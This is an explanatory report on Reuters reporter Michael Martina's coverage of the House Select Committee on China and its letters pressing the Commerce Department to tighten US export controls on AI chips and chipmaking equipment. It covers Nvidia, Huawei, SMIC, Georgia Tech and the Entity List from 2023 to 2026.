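# Michael Martina's Reuters reporting on the House China committee and chip export controls

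## Michael Martina, the House China committee and US chip export rules

Michael Martina is a Reuters reporter in Washington who covers relations between the United States and China. His subjects include a select committee that the US House of Representatives created in 2023 to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's leaders have repeatedly questioned which American computer chips and which chipmaking machines Chinese companies may buy, and whether the US Commerce Department enforces the limits. They often make their demands in letters, some of which Reuters was the first to report. Martina wrote only part of that coverage, and colleagues, including Stephen Nellis in San Francisco, wrote many of the chip stories.

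### Martina's beat

Martina reported from China before he moved to Washington. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian lists five of his stories from 2011 to 2014, including ones on the activist Chen Guangcheng's escape from house arrest, China's awkward position between Sudan and South Sudan, and the basketball player Dennis Rodman's return from North Korea.

The Japan Times keeps an author page for Martina that is a useful dated list of his stories from the Washington years. Two versions of the page list 26 stories from April 2024 to June 2025. Taiwan comes up repeatedly, including in stories on arms purchases and on its president's planned stop in Hawaii. Other stories cover Harvard's ties to China, rare-earth magnets, and US visa sanctions against Thai officials who had deported Uyghurs. Two from June 2025 cover Israel's strikes on Iran.

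Only three of the 26 are mainly about chips or the rules on selling them. One, from July 2024, is about illicit chip shipments to Russia through China. Another reports that Georgia Tech was ending partnerships in China after lawmakers asked about its semiconductor research. In the third, a US official accuses the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of helping China's military and evading export controls. Only one entry, in the older version of the page at The Japan Times, names the select committee. It is about fentanyl and reports the committee's April 2024 finding that China was subsidising the American drug crisis. The sample is limited because a newspaper's editors choose which wire stories to run, but it suggests that Martina is a diplomatic and security reporter who sometimes writes about chips.

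Martina appears to have published no opinion article on AI or export controls. The Japan Times labels a few of his pieces "analysis" or "focus" and runs the rest as plain news. An April 2025 analysis comes closest to an argument. It says that President Donald Trump's tariffs may defeat US strategic goals on China by building an economic moat around the United States, but the warning comes from analysts Martina consulted. He was still covering the subject in 2026, when *US wants stable relations with China but does not trust it* (Martina and Alper, 2026) reported on a State Department official's February appearance before Congress.

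### The select committee

The committee's full name refers to strategic competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, but in press releases it calls itself the Select Committee on China. The House passed the resolution creating it on 10 January 2023. Its first chairman was Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican and a China hawk, meaning a politician who favours tougher policy towards China's government. In *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, a floor speech on the day the resolution passed, Gallagher (2023) recalled the diplomat George Kennan's view that the Soviet Union was perhaps the greatest task American diplomacy would ever face, and called the Chinese Communist Party an even greater test.

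The committee's powers were narrower than its rhetoric suggested. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), its "sole authority" is to investigate and submit policy recommendations, and it may hold public hearings as it does so. It cannot take legislative action on any bill, so it has to hand its proposals to a standing committee, one of the permanent panels that divide up the House's work and can vote a bill through to the full chamber. When a bill to tighten controls on AI chips moved forward in January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it. Gallagher's successor, John Moolenaar, cosponsored the bill and praised the vote in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). The select committee can also ask the Commerce Department to act, but cannot order it to.

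The committee can back its requests with subpoenas for testimony and documents. The House kept that power when it renewed the committee for 2025 and 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). In 2023 the House had told the committee to look into the "status" of the Chinese Communist Party's economic, technological and security progress. The renewal instead asks for recommendations on "countering" the party's threats in those areas, and adds ideological threats. Final reports are due by 31 December 2026, and the renewal expires with the 119th Congress.

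On 12 November 2026, Moolenaar and the chairmen of two other House committees sent what their press release called a second request to Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, its general counsel, Tim Teter, and Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary of commerce (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026)). Five days later, the House Select Committee on China's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) announced that Huang and Teter would come voluntarily for transcribed interviews on 1 and 2 December. It gave no date for Kessler. Committees usually hold such interviews in private, so the first public account came from the committee. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: NVIDIA's Top Lawyer Deepens National Security Concerns* (2026), the chairman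 complained that Teter could not give straight answers about Nvidia's compliance with export controls.

Gallagher led the committee until April 2024. At a hearing in July 2023, he compared American research spending to a bucket with massive holes and said that enforcing export controls would help plug them, Taylor (2023) reported for the American Institute of Physics. Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has been chairman since 20 April 2024.

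Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, for its first three years. On 5 January 2026 he announced that he would step down. He gave no reason, though The Washington Times (2026) noted that he was running for the Senate. The same day, House Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries named Ro Khanna of California to the post for the rest of that Congress (Office of House Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries, *Leader Jeffries Statement on the House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, 2026). Khanna's district includes parts of Silicon Valley (Northey, *Khanna becomes top Dem on minerals-focused China panel*, 2026). The Wikipedia article *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition* dates the handover to 23 January. Khanna still held the post in October and was pressing for a binding US-China agreement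 on catastrophic AI risks, according to the House Select Committee on China Democrats (2026). Nearly all stories from 2026 that mention "the committee's top Democrat" therefore mean Khanna, while those from 2023 to 2025 mean Krishnamoorthi.

The House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* require a majority vote before the committee issues a report, and let members file dissenting views. They give subpoena power to the chairman alone and set no procedure for letters. It matters who signs a letter because the chairman can write to the commerce secretary without a vote, and the Democrats may disagree with him. In *Top Democrat on US House China Committee Open to Nvidia H200 Sales*, Nellis reported one such disagreement, over a chip whose sale to China Moolenaar had questioned.

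### How the export rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. Its main tool is the export licence, which permits a sale that the rules would otherwise bar. A seller may need one because of the product, the buyer, or the American technology used to make the product abroad.

The current controls on the chips themselves date from October 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of certain advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The chip controls set technical thresholds, so a company can design chips to stay under them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia did this. The 2022 rules covered its H100, a leading AI chip, so Nvidia made the H800 for China, cutting the speed at which chips pass data to one another from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 BIS based the thresholds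 on total processing performance and performance density, roughly computing power per unit of area, which brought the H800 under the controls too. Nvidia then made the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processing cores.

The H20 shows how a licence requirement affects a sale. In 2024 Nvidia could have shipped a batch to a Chinese internet company with no military ties without a licence, because the chip fell below the thresholds. In 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, which BIS could grant or refuse. BIS approved sales in August 2025, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Permission does not guarantee a sale. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, but two months later an enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China,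 Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

BIS restricts sales to particular buyers through the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Selling controlled American goods to a listed organisation requires a licence, even where another Chinese customer could buy them freely. The list includes Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service described the list's weakness as covering only the parts of a company that BIS had named. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

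The Foreign Direct Product Rule applies US export controls to some goods made abroad. If a plant in Taiwan uses American machines or software to make a chip for Huawei, the chip is subject to US controls even if it never enters the United States. BIS extended the rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020 and to more chips and chipmaking equipment in 2024. Equipment is harder for the US to control alone because Dutch and Japanese firms sell much of it, so Washington also negotiated with both governments to bring their rules closer to its own.

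BIS keeps adjusting the export controls. In June 2026 the Trump administration moved to block sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China. In a statement from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the move as closing a loophole. How strict the controls should be remains disputed. Some companies and analysts want looser controls, arguing that these would keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips, while a ban encourages China to build its own. Their opponents reply that China's policy is to become self-reliant whatever Washington does, and that sales meanwhile make up for the shortfall in Chinese production. In its letters, the committee mostly sides with the opponents of looser controls.

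### How a letter becomes a news story

A letter from the chairman to the commerce secretary does not itself change any rule, so much of its effect depends on publicity. In a letter dated 28 January 2026, the chairman told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help (House Select Committee on China (2026)). Nellis (2026) reported the letter's contents that afternoon in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, describing it as "seen by Reuters". The committee issued its own press release the next day. The phrase "seen by" does not identify who supplied the copy. Given the timing, the committee's staff are the most likely source, but someone at the Commerce Department could also have supplied it.

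A month earlier, on 12 December 2025, Nellis reported that Moolenaar had asked Lutnick to explain Trump's decision on the H200, and the committee's release again came later, after four days. Other news organisations also get such letters. In January 2024 the Financial Times was first to report that the committee had asked the heads of Intel, Nvidia and Micron to testify, and a person close to the committee then confirmed it to a trade publication, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Select Committee Seeks Testimony From 3 Chipmakers* (2024).

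Going to a news agency first gives the committee wider reach, but it loses control of the wording. A wire reporter attributes the accusation and seeks a reply from the company or government accused. The Japan Times's summaries of Martina's stories include some of those replies. China denied the fentanyl finding, and Tencent and the battery maker CATL called their addition to a Pentagon list a mistake. In the DeepSeek case, both headlines attributed the claim to Moolenaar. The Reuters headline ended with the words "lawmaker says", and the committee's began with his name. The articles themselves differed more. Nellis reported what the chairman had said in a letter, while the committee wrote that the letter outlined "how Nvidia products were used" by DeepSeek, as though this were established (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)).

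The two accounts differed more over the H200 letter. Reuters led with a Republican chairman asking a Republican administration to explain itself. *Moolenaar: U.S. Winning the AI Race Against Weak Chinese Chip Sector* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) led with how far behind China was and praised the Commerce Department. The two would give readers different ideas of what Moolenaar was doing. Press coverage also influences the committee, since the letter cited media reports about Trump's decision.

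### Why authorship is hard to trace

Reuters sells its stories to other outlets, and each outlet decides what to do with the byline, the line that names the reporter. A radio group's website credited the DeepSeek story to "Thomson Reuters" at the top and named Nellis only in the text. The Hoover Institution's repost kept Nellis's byline in full. By that evening, Gairola (2026) had rewritten the story under a new byline as *Nvidia Aided China's DeepSeek In Advancing Powerful AI Models*, which mentioned Reuters as the place where the letter had appeared.

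Some outlets omit the reporter's name or give it only at the end. Hong Kong Free Press' *Author Archives* lists agency stories under an author called "Reuters", and the South African site Daily Maverick did the same with Reuters' *Taiwan to maintain 'close contact' with US on arms sales* (2026). That subject is close to Martina's beat, but the byline doesn't show whether he wrote the story. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), which reports a select committee finding, has a blank author field in its underlying data. The Indian site ThePrint ran Martina's February 2026 story from an automatic feed, which named him and Alexandra Alper only in a credit at the end.

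The place name that opens a wire story can help identify its reporter. Nellis's stories begin in San Francisco and Martina's usually in Washington, but many other Reuters reporters work in Washington too. Author pages can omit co-authors, as The Japan Times does when it lists stories under Martina's name. Some committee stories name no reporter. PYMNTS's *US Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over China's Access to Advanced Chip Tools* (2025) summarised a committee investigation into chipmaking equipment "according to Reuters", so readers need a copy with the original credit to find out who wrote the Reuters story.

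## 2023 to early 2024: Mike Gallagher's demands on Huawei, SMIC and AI chips

On 28 July 2023 Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, asking her to tighten the October 2022 chip controls. *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi* (2023), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, includes the full letter and credits Reuters with reporting it first. The Reuters story was Nellis's *U.S. lawmakers urge Biden administration to tighten AI chip export rules* (2023).

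### The July letter

The lawmakers argued that Chinese companies had found legal ways around the rules and could still buy chips good enough to train AI models. They asked for two changes.

One demand concerned the speed at which chips exchange data. Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and data exchange. Nvidia could therefore sell the H800 legally by slowing its data exchange, and the chip was still fast enough to be useful for AI. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wanted the data exchange limit "lowered sufficiently to prevent clever engineering", but named no figure. A limit below the H800's data exchange speed would have covered the H800, though Nvidia could then have slowed the connection again.

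The other change concerned cloud computing. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in an American data centre without any chip crossing a border. The lawmakers asked officials only to "closely consider" measures against this, and conceded that the matter was complicated.

Nellis called the letter stricter than a plan Reuters had reported in June, under which officials would consider only processing speed. The letter was stricter only if exceeding either limit would trigger the controls. If a chip still had to exceed both, keeping the second limit would exempt more chips than dropping it. The letter did not specify which rule its signatories wanted.

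Krishnamoorthi's signature made the request bipartisan, but Gallagher had already asked for more on his own. At a hearing on 20 July, he asked officials to ban all technology exports to Huawei and complained that new controls were stuck in "interagency purgatory", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for More China, Huawei Controls* (2023). This was before Huawei released the phone that became his main argument for a ban.

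### The Mate 60 Pro and the legal question

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro in late August, while Raimondo was visiting China. Before the trip, Gallagher and other lawmakers had told her in a letter, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published, that export controls "should not be up for negotiation". The Canadian research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and concluded that SMIC had made the phone's main chip with a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers denote newer generations of chipmaking, and American officials had hoped to keep China from reaching this one.

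The Washington think tank CSIS explained how SMIC probably made the chip in *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. The best machines for the job use extreme ultraviolet light, and their only maker, the Dutch company ASML, had no licence to ship them to China. SMIC could instead expose each chip several times on older machines, but this is slow, and as few as 15% of the chips on a wafer might work. SMIC had been making 7-nanometre chips in small numbers for more than a year, for Bitcoin mining. A popular phone would need far more, and CSIS doubted that SMIC could sustain that volume at a profit.

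The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US export law to chips that a foreign factory makes for Huawei with American tools, even when the factory is Chinese. In a statement on 6 September, reported by Nellis in *US lawmaker calls for ending Huawei, SMIC exports after chip breakthrough* (2023), Gallagher said SMIC "may have violated" the rule because it probably could not have made the chip without US technology. He wanted Commerce to end all US technology exports to Huawei and SMIC.

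His factual premise held up well. Fortune (2024) reported the following March that SMIC had used equipment from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. The legal conclusion was less certain because the equipment had reached China before the US and Dutch restrictions on selling it took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker SMIC 'potentially' broke US law to make Huawei's 7-nm*. That timing helps the sellers more than it helps SMIC, since the rule also covers what a factory makes with its machines and for whom. In March 2024, Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, whether SMIC had broken the rules. Estevez answered "potentially, yes" but would not discuss any investigation.

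Gallagher's own wording had hardened much faster. By 6 October he and McCaul were writing of "repeated violations of U.S. law". A day later, in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Chairman Gallagher Calls for Export Controls* (2023), he said that Huawei and SMIC had made the chip "in violation of our own export rules". Five months later, Estevez would still say only that there had "potentially" been a violation.

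### What Reuters added about licences

Alongside Gallagher's statement, Nellis reported that suppliers had received licences worth billions of dollars to sell to Huawei and SMIC despite the restrictions, and that about 90% of the licences were for sales to SMIC. Shepardson repeated the figure in a Reuters story eight days later.

The 90% looks like a mistake. Reuters had obtained the licensing records two years earlier, and Freifeld and Alper's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (2021) reported 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC. On those numbers, SMIC had about 62% of the licences and 41% of their value. The figure near 90% in the records is the share of applications to supply SMIC that BIS approved, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei,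 SMIC* (2021) also reported. Unless Reuters had other data, which neither 2023 story mentions, it presented an approval rate as a market share.

The dollar totals cover less than six months, from November 2020 to April 2021, and Commerce told Freifeld and Alper that companies use only about half of their licences. Most of the licences (80 of Huawei's 113 and 121 of SMIC's 188) were for goods that needed a licence only because of the buyer. The records support Gallagher's complaint that trade with both companies continued on a large scale, but they don't show how much of that trade helped SMIC make advanced chips.

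### The September and October letters

On 14 September, ten House Republicans, led by McCaul and including Gallagher, sent Estevez a letter with seven demands, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published. On 6 October, McCaul and Gallagher wrote to National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. The text of that letter is in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023).

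| Demand | 28 July | 14 September | 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the October 2022 chip rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limit Chinese companies' use of cloud computing | Consider it | No | Require a licence |
| Revoke existing Huawei and SMIC licences and refuse new ones | No | Yes | No |
| Put all Huawei and SMIC subsidiaries on the Entity List | No | Yes | No |
| Impose full blocking sanctions on both companies | No | Yes | Yes |
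| Bar imports of SMIC chips that pose security risks | No | Yes | No |
| Bring criminal charges against executives of both | No | Yes | No |
| Automatically list companies that miss a deadline for inspection | No | No | Yes |

Both letters asked for blocking sanctions, which go well beyond the loss of licences. These sanctions freeze a company's assets in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with it, which also shuts it out of the US financial system. Reuters readers may not have known about this demand. Shepardson reported the demands on licences, imports and criminal charges, but not sanctions. Nellis's *US lawmakers press White House for tougher enforcement of China chip rules* (2023) led with loopholes in the rules, and the longer version that the Malaysian site Selangor Journal credited to Reuters says only that the lawmakers wanted "immediate action" against the two companies.

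In the October letter, McCaul and Gallagher also attacked BIS, telling Sullivan that the bureau did not understand technology "at all" and listened more to the industries it regulates than to Congress. They asked what intelligence had changed Raimondo's mind between September, when she said she had seen "no evidence" that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale, and October, when she called its capabilities "deeply disturbing". The two remarks need not conflict, because a factory can make a worrying chip with poor yields. Estevez was still describing SMIC's process as "low-yield" the following March.

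No Democrat signed either letter, but some shared the concern. Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the area "might need additional sanctions", according to Semafor's *US lawmakers raise alarm over Huawei phone*.

### The chip industry's objection

American chip companies were already lobbying against further limits before the July letter. The chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington that month. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) warned that repeated, broad and sometimes unilateral restrictions would make US firms less competitive, disrupt supply chains and provoke Chinese retaliation. It asked the administration to hold off on new restrictions until officials had consulted industry and experts about the effects. In October, the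 association's *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) added that controls which allies do not share "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere".

McCaul responded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023) that the White House must put "national security ahead of commercial interests". That priority does not address the industry's claim that a unilateral ban can reduce American sales without stopping the buyer.

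The association gave no figures for that claim, but Alper and Freifeld (2024), in *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, reported an estimate that partly supports it. The head of the research firm Techcet told them that SMIC's most advanced plant could probably get most of its chemicals and parts from Chinese, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean suppliers, and that a sudden American cut-off might interrupt production for three to nine months. US suppliers of these goods could therefore permanently lose a customer, while SMIC lost less than a year of production. Chipmaking machines are much harder to replace, so the industry's argument is weaker for them, especially after the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to their own controls.

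### What Commerce did

BIS updated the rules on 17 October 2023. It met the aim of the July letter by removing the limit on data exchange, rather than lowering it, and relying on performance thresholds that covered the H800. On cloud computing, BIS only invited public comment, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The package covered more types of chipmaking equipment and put 13 Chinese entities on the Entity List, but included no blocking sanctions on Huawei or SMIC.

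McCaul said the rules "move the ball forward". In December he, Gallagher and Elise Stefanik, another senior House Republican, opposed giving BIS more money until it revoked Huawei's licences and cut SMIC off from US technology. These were matters of "political will", they wrote in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Gallagher, Stefanik, McCaul call on Commerce to strengthen export controls* (2023). In January 2024 Gallagher also asked Commerce to consider adding the Emirati AI company G42 to the Entity List because of its Chinese business ties, according to the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024).

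Commerce had begun to act against SMIC in late 2023, when it sent dozens of letters suspending suppliers' permission to sell to SMIC South, the company's most advanced plant, Alper and Freifeld reported. The 2022 rules had let suppliers with older licences keep shipping there, and the letters stopped at least one of them, the Massachusetts company Entegris, from shipping millions of dollars' worth of materials and parts. This met the demand to revoke SMIC's licences, but only for one plant. In 2024 Commerce revoked eight Huawei licences, according to Reuters' *Biden revoked 8 licenses for China's Huawei in 2024, document shows* (2024), though the September letter had asked it to revoke them all.

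It is unclear how much the lawmakers influenced these decisions. Officials were already considering a tighter chip rule in June, before Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote, and BIS attributed its new thresholds to public comments, technical developments and its own analysis. The case for influence is stronger on SMIC South, because Alper and Freifeld mention growing pressure from Republican China hawks. But they also report that the phone had prompted the administration's own review, which could have led to the same letters.

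### Martina's reporting in this period

None of these chip stories carries Martina's byline. Nellis wrote the ones on Gallagher's July, 6 September and October demands, and David Shepardson wrote the one on the 14 September letter. Some reprints don't make this clear. The South China Morning Post's copy of the 6 September story, for example, credits only Reuters.

Martina reported in May 2023, citing four sources, that BIS had drafted rules to revoke Huawei's licences, even for less sensitive technology, and that the defence and energy departments were ready to agree. The State Department held the plan back after the US shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon, because it wanted to reschedule Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing (Martina, 2023, *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon*). A State Department official denied that the deputy secretary,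 Wendy Sherman, had called Commerce to delay any action on Huawei.

McCaul (2023) soon cited the story in a letter to Blinken, with Martina's name in a footnote. Senator Bill Hagerty then raised it with Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce official, who replied that "we do not have a draft rule in place at this time" (Senator Hagerty's office, *Hagerty Asks Why Biden Administration Is Delaying Expanded Export Controls on Huawei*, 2023). One of Martina's sources had said that the rule "has been written". The two statements could both be true if Commerce had shelved the draft.

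Martina's stories about Gallagher himself dealt with other kinds of technology. In June 2023 Martina reported that Gallagher and nine other Republicans wanted to end a 1979 science agreement with China, which they said helped its military (Martina (2023), in *Republican lawmakers urge U.S. to scrap China science deal*). He also reported the opposing view that the United States would lose insight into Chinese research. The committee credited Reuters with that scoop too (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023), in *Gallagher*). In December he covered the committee's proposals for resetting economic ties, including new limits on American investment in China (Martina (2023), in *US committee offers 2024 legislative 'blueprint' for countering China*).

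Martina's closest coverage of the committee's export control demands was a story about biotechnology. In a February 2024 letter, Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi and two senators asked three departments to consider restrictions on WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug research company, and its affiliate WuXi Biologics. They asked Commerce to consider adding the companies to the Entity List, citing investment from funds linked to the PLA (Martina (2024), in *US lawmakers call for sanctions on China's WuXi AppTec biotech firm*). Martina saw the letter the day it was dated. WuXi AppTec did not reply to him in time, so he quoted an earlier statement objecting to lawmakers targeting the company "without a fair and transparent review of the facts".

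## 2024 to 2026: Georgia Tech, the Entity List and chipmaking equipment

John Moolenaar's first investigation as chairman concerned semiconductor research that the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) had done with Tianjin University in China. He wrote to Georgia Tech's president about it on 9 May 2024, less than three weeks after succeeding Gallagher. Martina reported the outcome in one of his few bylined stories about both the committee and semiconductors.

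### The Georgia Tech inquiry

In January 2024 Georgia Tech announced that researchers in Atlanta and Tianjin had made the first working semiconductor from graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Walt de Heer, the physicist behind it, called it a "Wright brothers moment". According to the newsletter *Is there a future for U.S.-China research collaboration?* (2024), the semiconductor was more than a decade away from use in devices.

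Tianjin University had been on the Entity List since December 2020, over trade secret theft and research for China's military. The listing restricts what Georgia Tech may export to Tianjin, but does not bar the two universities from working together. In internal guidance, Georgia Tech told staff to seek advice on every proposed activity and warned that even an accidental breach could bring criminal penalties.

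Moolenaar, Senator Roger Wicker and Representative Virginia Foxx, all Republicans, signed the letter, which the House Committee on Education and the Workforce (2024) published. They objected that a Georgia Tech institute with Pentagon funding had supported the graphene work. They also objected to the Tianjin laboratory's partners, which included Bright Stone, whose subsidiary supplies the PLA, and an electronics firm that had submitted at least 490 bids to PLA entities.

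The lawmakers also asked about Chinese funding. Georgia Tech had reported about $5.3 million from China for its Shenzhen programmes in 2020 and 2021, but not the $250 million or more that Shenzhen's government had allocated to build a campus for them. The disclosure rules cover gifts to a university and contracts with it, so Georgia Tech had to report the construction money only if it counted as one or the other.

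According to *The Select* (2024), the newsletter of the House Select Committee on the CCP, Reuters was the first to report the letter, but the newsletter doesn't name the reporter. Martina (2024) wrote the September follow-up, *Georgia Tech to end China partnerships following concerns over military ties*. Georgia Tech said on 6 September 2024 that it would end its research and teaching partnerships in Tianjin and Shenzhen. A spokesperson told Martina that Tianjin University had had "ample time to correct the situation" but was still on the Entity List, which made the partnership "no longer tenable". About 300 students could finish their degrees.

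The university did not accept the committee's allegations. Its provost, Steven McLaughlin, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that an internal review had found "no evidence whatsoever" of a threat to national security, and that leaving was inevitable because Tianjin showed no sign of coming off the list. The inquiry seems to have at least hastened the exit, since Georgia Tech left four months after the letter, having stayed for more than three years after the listing.

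Martina also reported that the Georgia Tech researcher who led the Tianjin project defended it, saying that all its results were public and that the collaboration had passed extensive legal reviews. That is a reasonable answer to the suspicion of illegal exports but a weaker one to the complaint about partners, since people working side by side learn things that never appear in a paper. China's embassy told Martina that treating normal academic exchange as a security threat was an "unwarranted smear campaign".

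### What the exit may have cost

The sharpest criticism came nearly a year later from Richard Vigilante, an editorial director at a publishing company, writing in The Free Press. He called the graphene semiconductor possibly the most important technological development of the century so far, and said that graphene devices would compute at least 100 times faster than silicon ones. He said that Chinese investors had invested several hundred million dollars, while China hawks had scared American investors away. He concluded that with Georgia Tech gone, China would have the technology to itself (Vigilante (2025), in *Why the U.S. China Hawks Are Hurting the U.S*).

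Some of his details are wrong, including his statement that Georgia Tech "surrendered immediately". He also wrote that several other Republican members of the committee had signed the letter, but the other signatories were a senator and the chairwoman of a different House committee. His claim of exclusive Chinese control is doubtful because he says himself that the two universities owned the intellectual property jointly, and leaving a partnership does not normally cancel a share in what it has already produced. The United States more plausibly lost a part in the next stage of the work, including access to whatever the Tianjin researchers learn from now on.

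Before Vigilante wrote, the House Select Committee on the CCP had published *Moolenaar on Georgia Tech's Decision to Cut Ties with Tianjin University* (2024), in which its chairman praised Georgia Tech for putting national security first and hoped that others would follow. The committee had also examined joint institutes involving Berkeley and Pittsburgh. It said that China controlled the governance, curriculum and funding of all three universities' joint institutes, and used much of the research to build up its defence industry.

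Both sides therefore think the research is valuable but disagree about who benefits from the collaboration. If the technology is more than a decade from use, neither side can yet point to results.

### Huawei's supplier network

On 16 October 2024 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Commerce Department that Huawei's "clandestine chip network" appeared to include three chipmakers that did not carry its name: SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. None was on the Entity List.

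The House Select Committee on the CCP described the connections in an October 2025 report on chipmaking equipment. An investment company belonging to the Shenzhen city government owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu. It also owns Pengxinwei, a Huawei plant that Commerce had listed in December 2022, and SiCarrier, which is trying to build Chinese replacements for foreign chipmaking machines. The ownership evidence on SiEn was thinner. Huawei had once held serious talks about investing in it.

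Commerce put all three on the Entity List in December 2024, less than two months after the letter. Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) mentioned the warning and the listings in the same sentence, which suggests they are connected. The letter may have sped up the listings, but the committee itself says the government had "long noted concerns" about companies associated with the three.

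By then, all three had bought a lot of equipment, ranking among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the world's five leading makers between 2022 and 2024.

### The Entity List and the Pentagon list

A month after those listings, the Defense Department added the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the memory chipmaker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) to a different list. The Japan Times carries a story on the additions under Martina's name. The two lists have different effects, though news stories often call both blacklists.

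The Pentagon list identifies companies that have ties to China's military or help merge civilian and military industry. Unlike the Entity List, it does not by itself require American suppliers to get an export licence.

BIS has often approved sales to companies on the Entity List. When it listed SMIC in 2020, it adopted a presumption of denial only for equipment uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one equipment maker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained these figures, thought the approved machines were very likely not advanced. Even so, the approvals show that a listing's effect depends heavily on the licensing policy behind it.

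CXMT is only on the Pentagon's list, but separate rules on advanced chip production still restrict what American suppliers may sell it. A sister company with the same ultimate owner was on no US list, and all five leading equipment makers sold to it.

### The equipment inquiry

In November 2024 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. They asked each company for its revenue from China, its 30 largest Chinese customers, its licence applications and the machines it had shipped, by model. They also rejected in advance the argument that tighter controls would damage the industry, writing in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024) that controls and a thriving industry were not "mutually exclusive".

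All five companies cooperated, which gave the committee sales data that companies do not normally publish. The committee reported on 7 October 2025 that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion with them in the companies' 2024 fiscal years, 66% more than in 2022. The $38 billion was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. The committee stressed that it was not alleging any breach of the law, and Reuters repeated this when it reported the total. The copy of the Reuters story on the Pakistani site ARY News has a San Francisco dateline and names no reporter, so nothing in it shows that Martina wrote it.

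The committee also compared American and foreign sales to Chinese companies that were already on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list or a Treasury list that limits investment. In 2024 the three American companies together sold these customers $786 million of equipment, Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML sold them $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen by 56% since 2022, while the share of the two foreign companies' combined revenue that came from such customers had more than tripled.

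Much of that gap comes from US rules. ASML and Tokyo Electron can usually sell to a firm on the Entity List without a US licence because Washington exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its latest extension of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Those countries' own rules are also narrower than the US ones.

### Why the committee wanted countrywide bans

The report's main recommendation was to stop relying on lists of named companies and bar sales of much more equipment to all of China. Its best evidence was about what customers did after a listing.

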